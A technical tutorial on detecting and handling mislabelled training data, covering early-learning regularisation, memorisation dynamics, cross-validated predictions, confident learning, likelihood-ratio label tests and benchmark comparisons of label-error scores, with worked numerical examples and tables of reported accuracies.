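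Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages, so they are not peculiar to deep networks. The proof assumes two clusters of points, each much wider than the distance between the cluster centres, in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the direction that separates the clusters, so it predicts the true labels of more mislabelled points. It then uses the many remaining directions to fit every wrong label, and the proof depends on having enough dimensions for this.

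### Holding on to the early predictions

Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues drew from this analysis, lets training continue without the second stage. For each training example, the method keeps a target, which is a running average of the network's past predictions:

new target = β × old target + (1 − β) × current prediction

It then adds a term to the loss, where p is the current prediction and t is the target:

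loss = cross-entropy + λ × log(1 − Σ p × t)

The sum runs over the classes and measures the agreement between prediction and target. It is close to 1 when both give nearly all their probability to the same class. As it approaches 1, the logarithm falls steeply, so the loss is lower when the network stays close to its earlier predictions.

Take again the dog photograph labelled "fox", with predicted probabilities of 0.69 for dog, 0.21 for fox and 0.10 for cow, and suppose that the target is 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The agreement is 0.59. With cross-entropy alone, the derivatives for the three scores are 0.69, −0.79 and 0.10, as before. The derivative of the new term is

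λ × p × (agreement − t) / (1 − agreement)

which for λ = 3, the value that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, comes to about −1.06, 0.67 and 0.39. The totals are −0.37, −0.12 and 0.49. A step now raises the dog score three times as much as the fox score, and "dog" increases its lead.

The new term also stops correctly labelled examples fading from the gradient as they would in ordinary training. When the network gives a correctly labelled dog a probability of 0.98, cross-entropy pushes the dog score with a strength of only 0.02. If the target is also 0.98, the new term adds about 1.45. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and target, but the network then overfitted the targets.

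On CIFAR-10 the method raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% symmetric noise, from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80%, and from 80.1% to 90.1% with 40% class-dependent noise. On Clothing1M the gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 72.9%. Galatolo and colleagues found a gain of more than 12 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, but their plain cross-entropy baseline was about 15 points below Liu and colleagues' baseline, which probably inflates the difference. They also found that the method lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 73.7% with the original CIFAR-100 labels.

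### When the early window is missing

Language models can also learn the general rule before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums. For 5% of the sums, they replaced the answer with a random number in which every digit was wrong, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. They scored the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct digit for about 100% of the corrupted sums, though it had trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 that accuracy fell as the model memorised the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still answering new sums almost perfectly. A search for disagreements between the model and its labels would therefore have found almost every planted error at step 4,000 but almost none at the end of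 training.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones with several optimisers and noise rates. Its accuracy on new sums improved only long after it had fitted the whole training set, a delay known as grokking, so its early predictions would have been useless for finding the errors.

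The two studies differ in several conditions. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. They calculated that the correct and wrong labels then pull the model in partly opposite directions, but that each example in the smaller, mislabelled group gains more per update. They expect this effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, which most practitioners use, because each batch contains different wrong labels.

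Their own test on handwritten digits also suggests that the network fits wrong labels better than right ones only briefly. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after the first epoch, and 6.5% and 46.3% after the second. Training was full-batch, so each epoch was a single update, and 10.9% is about what guessing would give.

The form of the input probably matters more for the long delay. Du and colleagues wrote numbers as digits, so different sums have parts in common. Liu and Lu gave each number its own symbol, with nothing to show that 41 is next to 42. For an untrained network, right answers are then as arbitrary as wrong ones, and there is no easy pattern to learn first. Photographs and ordinary text are closer to the inputs Du and colleagues used. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier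 work that found three phases in fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on noisy labels: fitting, settling and memorisation.

### What survives inside a network that has memorised

Sometimes there are no checkpoints from early in training, only the finished model. Its output no longer disagrees with the labels, but its hidden layers may still contain the right answer. Du and colleagues took sums with wrong labels and read out a prediction at each layer of their four-layer model. At layer 2 the prediction was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At layer 3 it was the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%.

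Liu and Lu recovered the rule for modular addition from networks trained with 80% wrong labels. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. This works because the solution to modular addition is periodic, which can't be assumed of a solution for classifying photographs. When they selected whole neurons without using that knowledge, accuracy improved much less.

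*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes a more general method. It collects a hidden layer's outputs for all the training images with a given noisy label, finds the main directions in which those outputs vary, and assigns a new image to the class whose directions its own output lies closest to. In the best case on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, this classifier was more than twice as accurate on test images as the network itself. That somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the networks were trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting and their own accuracy was low.

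A follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), tracked this hidden accuracy through training. It mostly rose with the network's own accuracy to an early peak, then fell less steeply and levelled off higher. The accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier trained on the hidden layers tended to fall along with the network's, perhaps because the classifier was also fitting the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the network's last-layer weights with one direction per class, computed from the last hidden layer. This immediately improved accuracy in most of the networks, but not in the 18-layer one, the most modern they tested. The gain often faded when they resumed ordinary training.

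Those results are for test images. Finding label errors depends on where the mislabelled training examples end up, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that in a BERT model trained on film reviews with 10% wrong labels, the mislabelled reviews often remained more similar to their true class in the last hidden layer. Li and colleagues examined the corresponding layer of networks that had fitted nearly all their wrong labels, and found that the nearest other class was the true one for at most 8% of the mislabelled images. Fitting the labels had therefore moved the images away from their true class. The film reviews are the easier case because they have only two classes and a low noise rate.

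Li and colleagues found a better signal in the gradient, which gives the direction in which each example would change the network's weights. The gradient is a pattern multiplied by one minus the probability the network assigns to the given label. As the network memorises the label, this multiplier shrinks towards zero but the pattern remains, and dividing the gradient by its total size removes the multiplier. Their method averages the patterns of images with the same given label, then finds the other class whose average is most similar to an image's pattern. It recomputes the pattern as if the image had that class's label and flags the image if the new label fits better.

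In fully memorised networks, this method found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and 94–98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It tends to miss errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N it found 28% of the errors between classes in the same broad group and 54% of those between classes in different groups.

### Predicting on held-out data

A network can't memorise a label that is not in its training set. K-fold cross-validation uses this to obtain a held-out prediction for every example:

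1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into k equal parts, called folds, each with about the same mix of given labels. Five and ten are common choices for k.
2. Set one fold aside and train a new network on the others.
3. Record the network's class probabilities for the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, starting from fresh weights each time.
5. Join the k sets of predictions, so that each example has one prediction from a network that did not train on it.

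The fresh weights matter because a network already fine-tuned on the full noisy dataset has been trained on every label, so starting from it can carry memorised errors into all k networks.

Each network trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, so training all k networks takes k − 1 times the compute of one ordinary run, or four times for five folds and nine times for ten. Using fewer folds takes less compute but leaves less data for each network, which hurts rare classes most. Li and colleagues used four folds, trained each network for about six minutes, and passed the predictions to confident learning, a method for picking out likely errors. The whole procedure took about 23 minutes, against 14 seconds for their gradient method. It flagged 93% as many images as there were errors, compared with 74% for the gradient method, but 85% of its flags were correct, against 94% for the gradient method.

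Memorisation still affects held-out predictions, because each network can memorise the wrong labels in its own training folds and become less accurate on other images. Suppose 20,000 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, spread evenly over ten classes, and the networks are 82% accurate on held-out images. They will disagree with about 19,600 of the wrong labels, but also with 5,400 of the 30,000 right ones. At 90% accuracy, the false alarms fall to 3,000. It therefore makes sense to stop each network early as well as using held-out predictions. Li and colleagues trained their cross-validation networks for 10 epochs instead of 40.

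Random folds also fail when examples are not independent. Suppose a seller uploads two nearly identical photographs of a hoodie and mislabels both as "jacket". With five folds, there is an 80% chance that they end up in different folds. The network that predicts the first photograph has then trained on the second, and may have memorised its label and repeat the error. With ten folds the chance rises to 90%, so adding folds makes the problem worse. The solution is to put near-duplicates, or everything from one seller, in the same fold.

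An annotator's habits can also leak between folds. If one person labels every black fox "dog", a random split puts most of those errors in the training folds, where the network can learn the habit and repeat it on the held-out images. Putting all of one annotator's labels in the same fold prevents this if other people labelled similar animals correctly. If all the annotators make the same mistake, no way of splitting the data will reveal it.

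### Choosing a set-up, and spotting a bad one

Warm-up is the period of ordinary training before anyone uses the predictions. Its best length varies too much between projects to copy. Li and colleagues' pretrained network was ready after two epochs, while a network trained from random weights usually needs many more. If the warm-up is too short, the network disagrees with many correct labels, often across whole classes that it rarely predicts.

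The agreement between predictions and training labels shows whether the warm-up was too long. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a network that agrees with 75% of them must be reproducing the wrong label for at least 15% of the dataset, which is more than a third of the errors. When the noise rate is unknown, one can hold out some of the noisy data. If agreement keeps rising on the training examples but stalls or falls on the held-out ones, the network is memorising.

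Another test needs no labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) give random labels to a small batch of examples, take one training step on it, and record how much the loss on that batch falls. They then discard the step and continue normal training. The average fall over training, which they call susceptibility, is larger for networks that memorise easily. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong labels fitted, across a range of architectures. Choosing networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy gave an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% when the true labels were used to choose.

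Signals based on confidence are less reliable. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a measure that peaks when predictions are midway between uniform and certain, and stopped training at the peak. On handwritten digits, this rule did about as well as established ones with up to 40% symmetric noise, but much worse from 60%. At the higher noise rates, the peak came when the network's average confidence was about 0.6. At 60% noise, a network that has memorised nothing should have an average confidence of only about 0.4, so the network had probably begun to memorise before training stopped. The rule also did worse than established ones when every wrong label was the next digit up.

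Averaging predictions over several epochs smooths out chance changes between epochs, but on its own it only delays memorisation. With β = 0.7, the value Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, predictions from ten or more epochs ago make up less than 3% of the average, compared with 35% at β = 0.9. Early-learning regularisation avoids the problem because it also uses the average in training. Without this, the average's rate of disagreement with the training labels falls towards zero a few epochs after the network's own.

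Liu and colleagues also tested a running average of the network's weights, and a pair of networks that each take their targets from the other's predictions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels.

| | No weight averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Two networks | 73.5 | 80.1 |
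| One network, mixup | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Two networks, mixup | 84.8 | 88.6 |

A second network doubles the computation and adds only one point by itself, though it helps more in combination with the other techniques. At 40% noise all eight versions scored between 90.8% and 93.7%, so the added techniques matter mainly when the labels are very noisy. Two networks trained on the same labels can also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

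Using frozen pretrained features often takes the least compute. The linear classifier described in the previous section hardly memorises, provided that its features come from a network that did not train on the noisy labels. Cross-validation adds little compute because the features are computed only once. An option between frozen features and full fine-tuning is to limit which parameters can change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence that small trainable adapters resist label noise better than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20–60%.

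One can choose between these set-ups without clean labels by comparing how often each agrees with given labels it did not train on. Toner and Storkey showed that under symmetric noise, the set-up that agrees more often is more accurate. When annotators' mistakes follow a visible feature, the comparison can favour the set-up that best reproduces those mistakes.

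## Deciding which disagreements are label errors

When a held-out prediction differs from the given label, at least one of them is wrong. Which is more likely to be wrong depends on how often the labels are wrong, how often the model is wrong, and the model's confidence in that prediction.

### What share of disagreements to expect

The table shows the number of images with each outcome at two noise rates, for 10,000 images in ten classes and a model that is 95% accurate on the true labels. We assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes and that both are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

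| | 10% noise | 3% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 300 |
| Disagreement, label right and model wrong | 450 | 485 |
| Disagreement, label wrong and model right | 950 | 285 |
| Disagreement, both wrong | 44 | 13 |
| All disagreements | 1,444 | 783 |
| Share of disagreements that are label errors | 69% | 38% |
| Wrong labels after adopting every prediction | 500 | 500 |

The model raises about the same number of false alarms at both noise rates, but at 3% noise there are far fewer real errors to find. Replacing every disputed label makes the labels identical to the predictions, so their error rate becomes the model's 5%. The error rate therefore falls from 10% to 5% in the first dataset and rises from 3% to 5% in the second. Under these assumptions, replacing every disputed label helps only when the noise rate is higher than the model's error rate.

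Human review works even when the noise rate is low. In the 3% case, a reviewer looks at 783 images instead of 10,000, and those 783 include 298 of the 300 wrong labels. A rule that sends labels to a reviewer can therefore be much looser than one that changes them automatically.

The noise rate is usually unknown, and it is hard to infer from the disagreement rate because the estimate depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A disagreement rate of 7.8% implies 3% noise if the model is 95% accurate, but about 1% if it is 93% accurate and 5% if it is 97% accurate. Estimating the accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 images with trusted labels. When very few labels are wrong, most of the flagged labels are correct. Only about 0.5% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set are known to be wrong, which helps explain why reviewers upheld the given label on most of the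 images flagged there.

Real mistakes are not independent either. Some images mislead the model and the annotators in the same way, so they agree and the error stays hidden. Other images are just hard. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) warns that with medical images, a disagreement may reflect a difficult diagnosis rather than an annotation error.

### Where the argmax rule goes wrong

The simplest rule flags every label that differs from the model's most probable class. It treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%, and it assumes that the model's probabilities are comparable across classes.

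That assumption fails when the model is overconfident in one class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which the model's probability for one class is so inflated that it is the highest on every example. The argmax rule then flags every example labelled as another class. In milder cases, it flags only those on which the favoured class narrowly has the highest probability.

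Unbalanced classes have a similar effect. Suppose a dataset has 900 images of dogs and 100 of foxes. If an image's features are equally typical of both, a well-trained model gives "dog" a probability of 90%, because nine out of ten such images show dogs. "Fox" reaches an even chance only when the features are nine times as common among foxes as among dogs. Among borderline images, the argmax rule will therefore flag many "fox" labels and few "dog" labels, and replacing the labels with its predictions would shrink the rarer class.

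### A threshold for each class

Confident learning replaces the comparison between classes with a comparison within each class. It needs only the given labels and held-out probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. For each class, average the self-confidence of all the examples with that given label. This average is the class's threshold.
2. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their own threshold. If there is one, count the example as that class. If there are several, choose the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the example out.
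3. Build a table with a row for each given label and a column for each estimated true class, and count the examples in each cell. Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint. The examples off the diagonal are the suspected label errors.
4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that given label, then divide by the size of the dataset. The result estimates how often each combination of given and true label occurs.

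Here are ten images with invented probabilities from a model that leans towards "dog".

| Image | Given label | P(dog) | P(fox) | P(cow) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | **fox** |
| 5 | fox | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | fox |
| 6 | fox | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | fox |
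| 7 | fox | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 | fox |
| 8 | fox | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **dog** |
| 9 | cow | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | cow |
| 10 | cow | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | left out |

The threshold for "dog" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.44 for "fox" and 0.675 for "cow". Image 7 has a higher probability of "dog" than of "fox", so the argmax rule flags its label as an error. Confident learning doesn't, because 0.52 is below the "dog" threshold and 0.46 is above the "fox" threshold. Image 10 doesn't reach any threshold, so it isn't counted.

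| Given label | Estimated dog | Estimated fox | Estimated cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| fox | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| cow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scaling changes only the last row, where the 1 becomes 2 because two images have the label "cow". The estimated noise rate is then 2 out of 10, or 20%, while the argmax rule flags three labels. Thresholds can also flag a label that matches the argmax prediction. If an image with the same probabilities as image 7 had the label "dog", and the thresholds stayed the same, confident learning would count it as a fox.

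The average works as a threshold because it moves with the model's bias. If a model adds 0.1 to its probability of "dog" on every image, the "dog" threshold also rises by 0.1, and the same images pass it.

We can treat every example in the off-diagonal cells as a suspected error, or use the table only to estimate the number of errors and rank examples to choose which ones to remove. One ranking method removes the estimated number of errors for each given label, starting with the examples with the lowest self-confidence. The other removes the estimated number for each off-diagonal cell, starting with the examples where the predicted probability of the suspected class exceeds that of the given label by the most. In this example, both ranking methods pick images 4 and 8.

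### When confident learning finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The first version of the proof requires that the noise depend only on the true class and that the model's probabilities be ideal, meaning that they equal the labelling rates of the image's true class. If annotators label 90% of foxes "fox" and 10% "dog", the model must give every fox a probability of 0.9 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". The right label must also be the most common one for each class, and each label must be more common among examples of its own class than among those of any other. Under these conditions the argmax rule finds every error too.

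The second version drops the requirement that the right label be the most common one, and the thresholds make this possible. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and wolves, and annotators label 55% of the wolves "dog" and 2% of the dogs "wolf". An ideal model gives each wolf a 55% probability of "dog", so the argmax rule classifies all the wolves as dogs. The thresholds are about 0.83 for "dog" and 0.43 for "wolf". A wolf's 55% for "dog" is below the "dog" threshold, and its 45% for "wolf" is just above the "wolf" threshold, so confident learning counts every wolf correctly. Applying thresholds to the same probabilities therefore fixes the mislabelled wolves, which an earlier section gave as a case that more data could not fix.

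The second version also tolerates errors in the probabilities, as long as they don't move any probability across its threshold and no example passes two thresholds at once. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024) gives the example of an ideal probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, where the model's estimate can be a third too low before the count changes. The margin is much smaller for the wolves, where an estimate of 0.42 instead of 0.45 would leave one uncounted.

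Neither version covers ambiguous images or noise that depends on the image, because both start from ideal probabilities that are the same for every member of a class. Both problems are common in real datasets, so the proofs explain why the thresholds help but do not guarantee exact results in practice.

### How well it works

To test the method on CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20%, 40% or 70% of the training labels using random transition matrices. They also varied the sparsity of the noise, which is the share of possible confusions between classes that never happen. With ten classes there are 90 possible confusions, so at 60% sparsity all the errors fall among 36 of them. They got held-out probabilities from four-fold cross-validation, removed the suspected errors, and trained a 50-layer network on the rest.

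At 20% and 40% noise, the off-diagonal cells of the confident joint contained 84–91% of the wrong labels (recall), and 67–78% of the flagged labels were wrong (precision). Between a fifth and a third of the removed images therefore had correct labels, but test accuracy at 60% sparsity shows that removing them did less harm than leaving the wrong labels in.

| Training data | 20% noise | 40% noise | 70% noise |
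|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, no cleaning | 78.2 | 57.3 | 26.8 |
| Argmax disagreements removed | 89.9 | 84.2 | 30.6 |
| Off-diagonal cells of the confident joint removed | 91.3 | 86.9 | 34.5 |
| Ranked removal for each off-diagonal cell | 90.9 | 87.2 | 36.4 |

At 40% noise, the argmax rule alone recovers 26.9 points, and the thresholds add another 2.7. So for a dataset with balanced classes, most of the benefit comes from removing suspect labels, and the choice of rule matters less. None of the methods works at 70% noise, probably because the first model is too poor to give useful probabilities.

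The Amazon Reviews dataset, on which 79% of reviews have five stars, is a better test of unbalanced classes. Northcutt and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a million reviews with one, three or five stars, and estimated that about 24% were mislabelled. After 50 epochs, the classifier was 84.4% accurate without cleaning, 90.0% after the argmax rule removed 291,000 reviews, and 90.1% after the confident joint removed 246,000. The test favours all these methods, because the researchers built the noisy training set by including the reviews that the methods had flagged.

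On ImageNet they used the ranked removal for each cell, then checked a random 500 of the flagged images. They found a real issue with 58% of them, but this includes images that show several objects and images whose classes overlap, so the share with a plainly wrong label is lower. Some of the largest off-diagonal cells show problems with the list of classes. The method counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs, and it found that ImageNet contains the class "maillot" twice. Merging such classes would be better than correcting their labels one by one.

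Later tests show how much the results depend on the noise. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on held-out predictions from a pretrained vision transformer. The last column of the table can be derived from the other three.

| Labels | Wrong labels (%) | Flagged (%) | Flags that were correct (%) | Wrong labels found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0 | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0 | 4.6 | – | – |
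| CIFAR-10N, "aggregate" | 8.3 | 5.8 | 92 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 39.4 | 34.3 | 93 | 81 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 34.7 | 84 | 70 |
| Food-101N | 19.2 | 19.8 | 46 | 48 |

On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, confident learning flagged almost exactly as many images as were mislabeled. But more than half of the flagged images had correct labels, and the method missed about half of the errors. An accurate estimate of the noise rate therefore does not show that the flags are accurate.

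The first two rows treat the original labels as correct. But the CIFAR-100 test set has many confirmed errors, so some of the flags on the training set probably mark real errors. Precision also fell when annotators tended to mistake a class for one similar class. With 40% of labels in each affected class moved to a partner class, 77% of the flags were correct on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that confident learning often ranked suspect labels in medical images about as well as the competing method but set its threshold poorly. On a set of chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia, it flagged only 42.3% of the wrong labels. A likely reason is that fine-tuned networks give most images probabilities close to 1. The threshold, which is the average self-confidence, is then so high that a mislabelled image with a 90% probability of its true class can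 fall below it.

### A test based on likelihood ratios

Zheng and colleagues asked how low the probability of the given label must be before it is safe to reject it. Their theorem for two classes, 0 and 1, rests on three assumptions:

- The noise depends only on the true class. Annotators label class 0 as 1 at a rate τ₀₁ and class 1 as 0 at a rate τ₁₀.
- Few examples are close calls. The share of examples whose clean probability η(x) lies within t of one half is at most C × t^λ, for some constants C and λ and all small enough t. Statisticians call this the Tsybakov condition.
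- The classifier's probabilities lie within a small distance ε of the noisy posterior on every example.

The threshold is

Δ = (1 − |τ₁₀ − τ₀₁|) / 2

and the theorem says that

P(the given label is the best label, but its predicted probability is below Δ) ≤ C × O(ε)^λ

If the classifier matches the noisy posterior exactly, every label that scores below Δ is wrong, meaning it differs from the best label. The bound on the probability that such a label is the best one grows as the classifier gets worse.

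Suppose annotators label 10% of foxes "dog" and 30% of dogs "fox". If η is the clean probability of a dog, the noisy probability of "dog" is

0.7η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.6η + 0.1

A clean probability of 0.5 becomes a noisy probability of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, so "dog" is the best label whenever the model gives it more than 0.4. The argmax rule uses a cut-off of 0.5 instead, so it wrongly rejects "dog" labels that score between 0.4 and 0.5. For example, it rejects the "dog" label on an image with a 55% clean probability of being a dog, because the noisy probability is only 0.43.

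The 0.4 threshold misses some wrong "fox" labels. "Fox" is the best label only if the model gives it at least 0.6, so a "fox" label that scores 0.57 is wrong, yet it passes both the threshold and the argmax rule. The theorem guarantees that labels scoring below Δ are wrong, but it doesn't cover labels above Δ. With known flip rates, one would use separate thresholds of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". Confident learning leaves this image undecided. With equal numbers of sharp dog and fox photographs, its thresholds would be about 0.63 for "dog" and 0.75 for "fox", and the image's scores of 0.43 and 0.57 reach neither.

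### Putting the test to use

With more than two classes, the ideal threshold depends on the whole transition matrix and on the clean probabilities, neither of which is known. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare the given label with the model's favourite:

likelihood ratio = probability of the given label / highest probability of any class

If the ratio is below a chosen value δ, the method replaces the given label with the argmax prediction, and otherwise it keeps the label. For the dog photograph labelled "fox" in the first section, the ratio is 0.21/0.69, about 0.30, so the label becomes "dog" for any δ above that. Setting δ = 1 gives the argmax rule. With a smaller δ, the method keeps a given label whose probability is only slightly below that of the predicted class.

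Another theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of ending up with the best label. The bound weakens as the classifier's error grows and as δ moves away from its ideal value. It is also reduced by the probability that the best label is neither the given label nor the prediction, since the test can only choose between those two.

The paper recommends a δ slightly below 1. In the example with flip rates of 10% and 30%, the ideal ratio for a "dog" label is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Compared with the argmax rule, a δ of 0.95 would accept only the additional labels that score between 0.487 and 0.5, so it would still reject most of the correct labels that the argmax rule rejects. The recommended setting suits noise with roughly equal flip rates across classes.

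To check their assumption about near-ties between the top two classes, Zheng and colleagues trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 labels and used its probabilities in place of the clean-label probabilities. They estimated C at 0.23 and λ at 1.04, so the top two classes are within 10 percentage points of each other on about 2% of images. The true share is probably higher, because networks trained on clean labels tend to be overconfident. With 20% of the labels wrong, almost none of the labels that scored below the threshold were the best label for their image.

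Because the test aims for the best label, it can overwrite true ones, as with the blurry garment that is 60% likely to be a shirt. Suppose that annotators handled the garment itself and mislabelled 10% of items in each direction. If the label is "T-shirt", the chance that it is true is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

The test would still change it to "shirt" for any δ above 0.72. Rejecting a label only when its noisy probability is below 0.18, rather than 0.5, keeps as many true labels as possible. This difference matters only for ambiguous images whose annotators knew more than the image shows. If they saw the same blurry photograph as the model, their label adds little information.

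### Correcting labels during training

AdaCorr, the training method that Zheng and colleagues built on this test, relabels the data while the network learns. On CIFAR it trains normally for 30 epochs, about the time the network takes to learn the general patterns. It then adds a second loss that keeps the network's predictions close to those it made at the end of this first stage. Ten epochs later it starts testing every training label after each epoch and training on the resulting labels. It updates the predictions used in the second loss once, 40 epochs after the first stage.

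The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In paired noise, all mislabeled examples of a class have the same wrong label. The six rival methods include Co-teaching, in which two networks select probably clean examples for each other.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Best of six rival methods | AdaCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 83.1 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
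| CIFAR-10, 40% paired | 84.5 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 42.1 | 51.1 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% paired | 44.7 | 49.2 | 49.8 |

On Clothing1M, AdaCorr reached 71.5% or 71.7% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. Early-learning regularisation, which changes no labels in the dataset, did slightly better. AdaCorr's gains are moderate and come from the test and the second loss together. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the share of correct labels rose as AdaCorr trained, and test accuracy collapsed with ordinary training but not with AdaCorr.

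### Ranking labels by how suspicious they are

Every method so far classifies each label as good or bad. If a person will review the suspected errors, a ranking is more useful, because the reviewer can start with the worst and stop when time runs out. Northcutt and colleagues found that ranking by normalised margin, which is the self-confidence minus the highest probability of any other class, works well. For the ten images above, it puts image 8 first (0.10 − 0.88 = −0.78), followed by image 4 (−0.35) and image 7 (−0.06). *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how cleanlab, the open-source package for confident learning, turns this margin into a label-quality score between 0 and 1.

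Many older scores are based on the training loss. Co-teaching (2018) treats the examples with the smallest current loss as clean, and DivideMix (2020) fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and assigns each example to one of them. These scores become less reliable once the model starts memorising wrong labels. A common measure of a score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, Li and colleagues found that the loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs and 0.76 after 40.

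A second group of scores averages over all of training, which includes the early epochs. Area under the margin (2020) averages the gap between the logit of the given label and the highest other logit. Dataset Cartography averages the probability the model assigns to the given label. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, train several networks and record how often each one predicts the given label over the epochs. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples at about the same time and wrong labels at different times, so a low average across networks suggests a label error.

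*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares most of these ideas in 17 settings with images and tabular data. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The researchers measured the percentage of wrong labels each method missed, which therefore equals the percentage of its flags that were false alarms.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% paired | CIFAR-10N "worst" | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
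|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Average margin (area under the margin) | 7.1 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Average self-confidence (Dataset Cartography) | 7.6 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Argmax rule, held-out | 9.3 | 33.1 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
| Confident joint, held-out | 23.8 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 66.3 |

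The most consistent method averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, then computes the margin between the given label and the most probable other class. It was not always the best, but it was close to the best in nearly every setting. This comparison matters most when the errors favour one class. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.30. Its loss is the same whether the other 0.70 belongs to one class or is spread evenly over nine, but another class is more probable only in the first case. On CIFAR-100 with paired noise, the margin missed 17.7% of the errors, while average self-confidence, which uses only the given label's probability, missed 41.4%.

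The confident joint did badly partly because it usually flagged fewer examples than the budget allowed, and the benchmark filled the remaining places at random. But the averaged margin also did better when Pickler and colleagues limited it to the same number of flags as the confident joint. The margin then missed 24.9% of the errors on the "worst" labels, and the confident joint missed 31.4%. The margin missed 40.5% on Food-101N and 50.1% on Clothing1M, compared with 68.1% and 52.1% for the confident joint. The confident joint's thresholds beat the argmax rule on paired noise, as the theory predicts, but lost to it on symmetric noise, where errors are spread evenly across classes.

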